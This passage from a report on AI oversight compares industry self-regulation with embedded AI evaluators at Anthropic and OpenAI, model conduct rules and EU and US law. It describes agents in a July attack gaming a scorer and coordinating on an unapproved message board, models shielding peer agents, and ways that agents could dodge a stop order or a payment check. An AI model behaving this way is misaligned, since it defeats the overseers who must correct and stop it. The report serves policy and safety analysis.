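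Lack of time can have the same effect by itself. Suppose the invoice agents hold 300 payments a day for the finance director to approve. She is competent, can open any record and block any payment, and owes the agents nothing. If she has an hour for the job, she has 12 seconds per payment, while phoning a supplier to check one takes five minutes. She will sign off almost all of them without properly checking them.

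### An industry that checked itself

Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry set up in 1989, was closer to a self-monitoring collective. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association agreed to follow more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify these reports. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

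King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used federal records to compare the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members.

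In some analyses, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme helped its members improve, and only weak evidence that it did harm. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and Responsible Care may have contributed to this by drawing critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

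King and Lenox suggest that chemical companies did worse than some self-governing fishing communities because the companies were protecting a shared reputation. They could improve it by changing what people thought, even if their plants released as much as before, whereas fishers who overfish soon catch less.

The nuclear power industry had a stronger arrangement. Its association inspected its own members, but it could also give its findings to the federal regulator, which had the power to close a plant. The association did this twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

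### What carries over to AI

The July agents also spent days trying to look legitimate to a scorer. A collective that reports on itself may likewise get better at writing reports without getting better at its job.

The lesson from Gujarat applies mainly to the organisations that check AI developers. An evaluator that accepts no money may still depend on the developer for access to its models. If the developer can choose another evaluator next time, the current one has some reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. METR admitted to a mild form of this when it said its wish not to discourage future invitations had affected some of its drafting.

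Two parts of the Gujarat reform would be hard to copy. Engineers could repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, but no standard instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer. Two competent evaluators might disagree for good reasons, or make the same mistake. The researchers also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. A public body could still choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

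### Evaluators inside AI companies

#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

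The importance of such removals became clear three weeks later, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

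METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and how much they must take on trust, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

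Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is sensible, since such information might worsen a race between companies, but it could justify removing almost any detailed evidence about how a leading developer makes progress. A second independent team with access to the same evidence could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

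Even so, these terms are better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

#### OpenAI's assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower, with four assessors who each have an agreed task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Staff from Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help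 OpenAI's researchers.

Assessors still have considerable access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that they may receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's project also covers models in training and in use inside OpenAI. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

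Critics object most strongly to the limits on talking to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager might well keep quiet.

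Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, which bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of published findings, but some important facts may exist only in people's memories and messages, such as why staff on call let the test continue after the alert in late June.

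OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the list. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack before OpenAI fired him, thinks the company is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

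OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable when a finding would show attackers a way into a system, but it needs a deadline, because a developer that can postpone a report indefinitely can in practice veto it.

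#### The July investigation

Before METR began work on the Hugging Face attack, it set out what a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

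The actual investigation was much smaller. OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. They could describe what the agents did but not test what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. Under the agreed questions, they also had little chance to find out what had failed at the company.

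| What an overseer needs | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | The July investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as an employee has | Selected models and records, with limits on talking to staff | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model |
| Independence | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and delay reports | OpenAI could remove anything not already public |
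| Competence | Specialist evaluators | Specialists with separate tasks | Specialists who relied on AI to read most of the record |
| Time | Eleven weeks for the research assessment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Six days |
| Authority to stop the system | None announced | None announced | None, and the attack was over |

The check in the last row is the weakest. An evaluator who discovers agents on an unapproved message board can tell the developer and, eventually, the public. That would have helped in July, when nobody at OpenAI was reading the transcripts. But OpenAI's staff had the June warning and let the test continue, so an evaluator who could only warn them again might not have changed the outcome.

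### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic tells Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Claude should not collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour, and should report such behaviour to its principals without being asked. If the agents around it are drifting towards something harmful or contrary to their principals' wishes, Claude should refuse to go along and tell a human if it can.

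The invoice company needs something close to this from agent 2, the last member to block changed account numbers. But Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Claude's reports go to the people it works for, so they achieve little if those people have stopped reading them.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to adopt aims of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or gathering resources. It also bars them from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Such a rule reduces the risk that a mistaken agent will accuse an innocent person, but it may also make an agent less willing to report a colleague unless its instructions clearly call for it. Some of the July agents decided that reporting was not their job, though there is no evidence that this rule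 was the reason.

Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The draft would require models to accept shutdown and put human control ahead of finishing a task. If a model can finish a task only by working around the rules, it should fail the task. An agent that followed this rule would have given up on an impossible ExploitGym task and reported that it could not find the flag. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

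Rules for individual models may leave gaps in a group. For example, an agent might obey an order to stop but first hand its work to another agent. To prevent this, the developer would have to tell agents that an order to stop covers the task as well as the agent doing it. The order would also have to reach every agent that might take over the task.

A published rule also only states what the developer wants, and the tests of peer protection showed that models do not always follow their instructions. An outsider needs to test whether models follow the rules, preferably with the models in groups, because a model that reports another agent when alone with a tester may not do so when nine others approve of what that agent did.

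### What the law requires

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to override its outputs and stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

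These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Of the five things an overseer needs, the two articles cover access, competence and authority quite well. They cover time less fully, although the organisation must give its overseers the support they need. They do not require independence, so the overseer could be a manager whose bonus depends on how many cases the system handles.

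The Act regulates AI systems and has no separate rules for groups of agents. If one developer sold the ten invoice agents together, they might count as a single system, in which case the stop button would have to stop all ten. If the company assembled them from several developers' products, each developer could supply a working stop button for its own agents, but nobody would clearly be responsible for stopping the whole group.

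Article 14 would probably not apply to the invoice office, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would be hard to apply to a test like ExploitGym. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses the problem more directly. It lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems among the things that developers of the most powerful models should consider when looking for serious risks.

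#### The United States

Congress has not passed any of the main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As in the Gujarat reform, the developer would no longer choose who examined it. The evaluators would still need enough expertise to understand what they saw, and might go easy on a company they hoped to work for later. They could also come under political pressure that a non-profit would not face.

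Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it would come too late to prevent an attack by a model still in development. Evaluators working inside the company could watch earlier stages, including large tests in which thousands of agents run at once.

Neither approach requires a regulator to treat each agent separately, but a regulator could easily end up doing so. An evaluator who tested the July research model by itself would have learned little about message boards, recruiters or how much weight agents gave a GO from a stranger. The law or the evaluators' instructions would need to require evaluators to also test agents in groups and inspect the channels between them.

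The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability may suit groups of agents better than design rules do. Hugging Face would want compensation for the attack whether one agent or 700 took part, and it should not have to prove which agent made the decisive mistake. But liability applies after the damage is done, and a developer may be unable to pay for a large enough disaster.

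### Do human checks cost too much?

People who build and use AI agents can reasonably object that compulsory human checks would make the agents pointless. Phoning suppliers about all 40,000 of the invoice company's monthly payments would take 21 full-time clerks. The checks might not add much safety either, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

The best reply is to reserve human checks for actions that nobody can undo. If 400 of the monthly payments go to new account numbers, calling those suppliers takes about 33 hours, or roughly a fifth of one clerk's time. The clerk is also more likely to stay alert than someone who must approve every payment. Similarly, users of Anthropic's coding agent seem to look harder at its plans than at its individual commands.

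The AI Act already requires something similar for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately.

This approach depends on deciding correctly which actions are irreversible. If agent 4 makes that decision, it can describe a new account as a correction to an old one, and the payment will never reach the clerk. Harm can also build up through small steps that each look reversible. For example, nobody can make the recipient of a copied file forget what was in it, even though copying seems harmless because the original remains.

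The company could ask its bank to hold every payment to an account the company has not paid before, and to release it only after the clerk has telephoned the supplier. The bank can identify those payments from its own records, so agent 4 cannot avoid the check by relabelling the account. A supplier with a new account might wait an extra day for its £8,200. The other 39,600 payments would go out as quickly as before, and the director's random samples would be the only human check on them.
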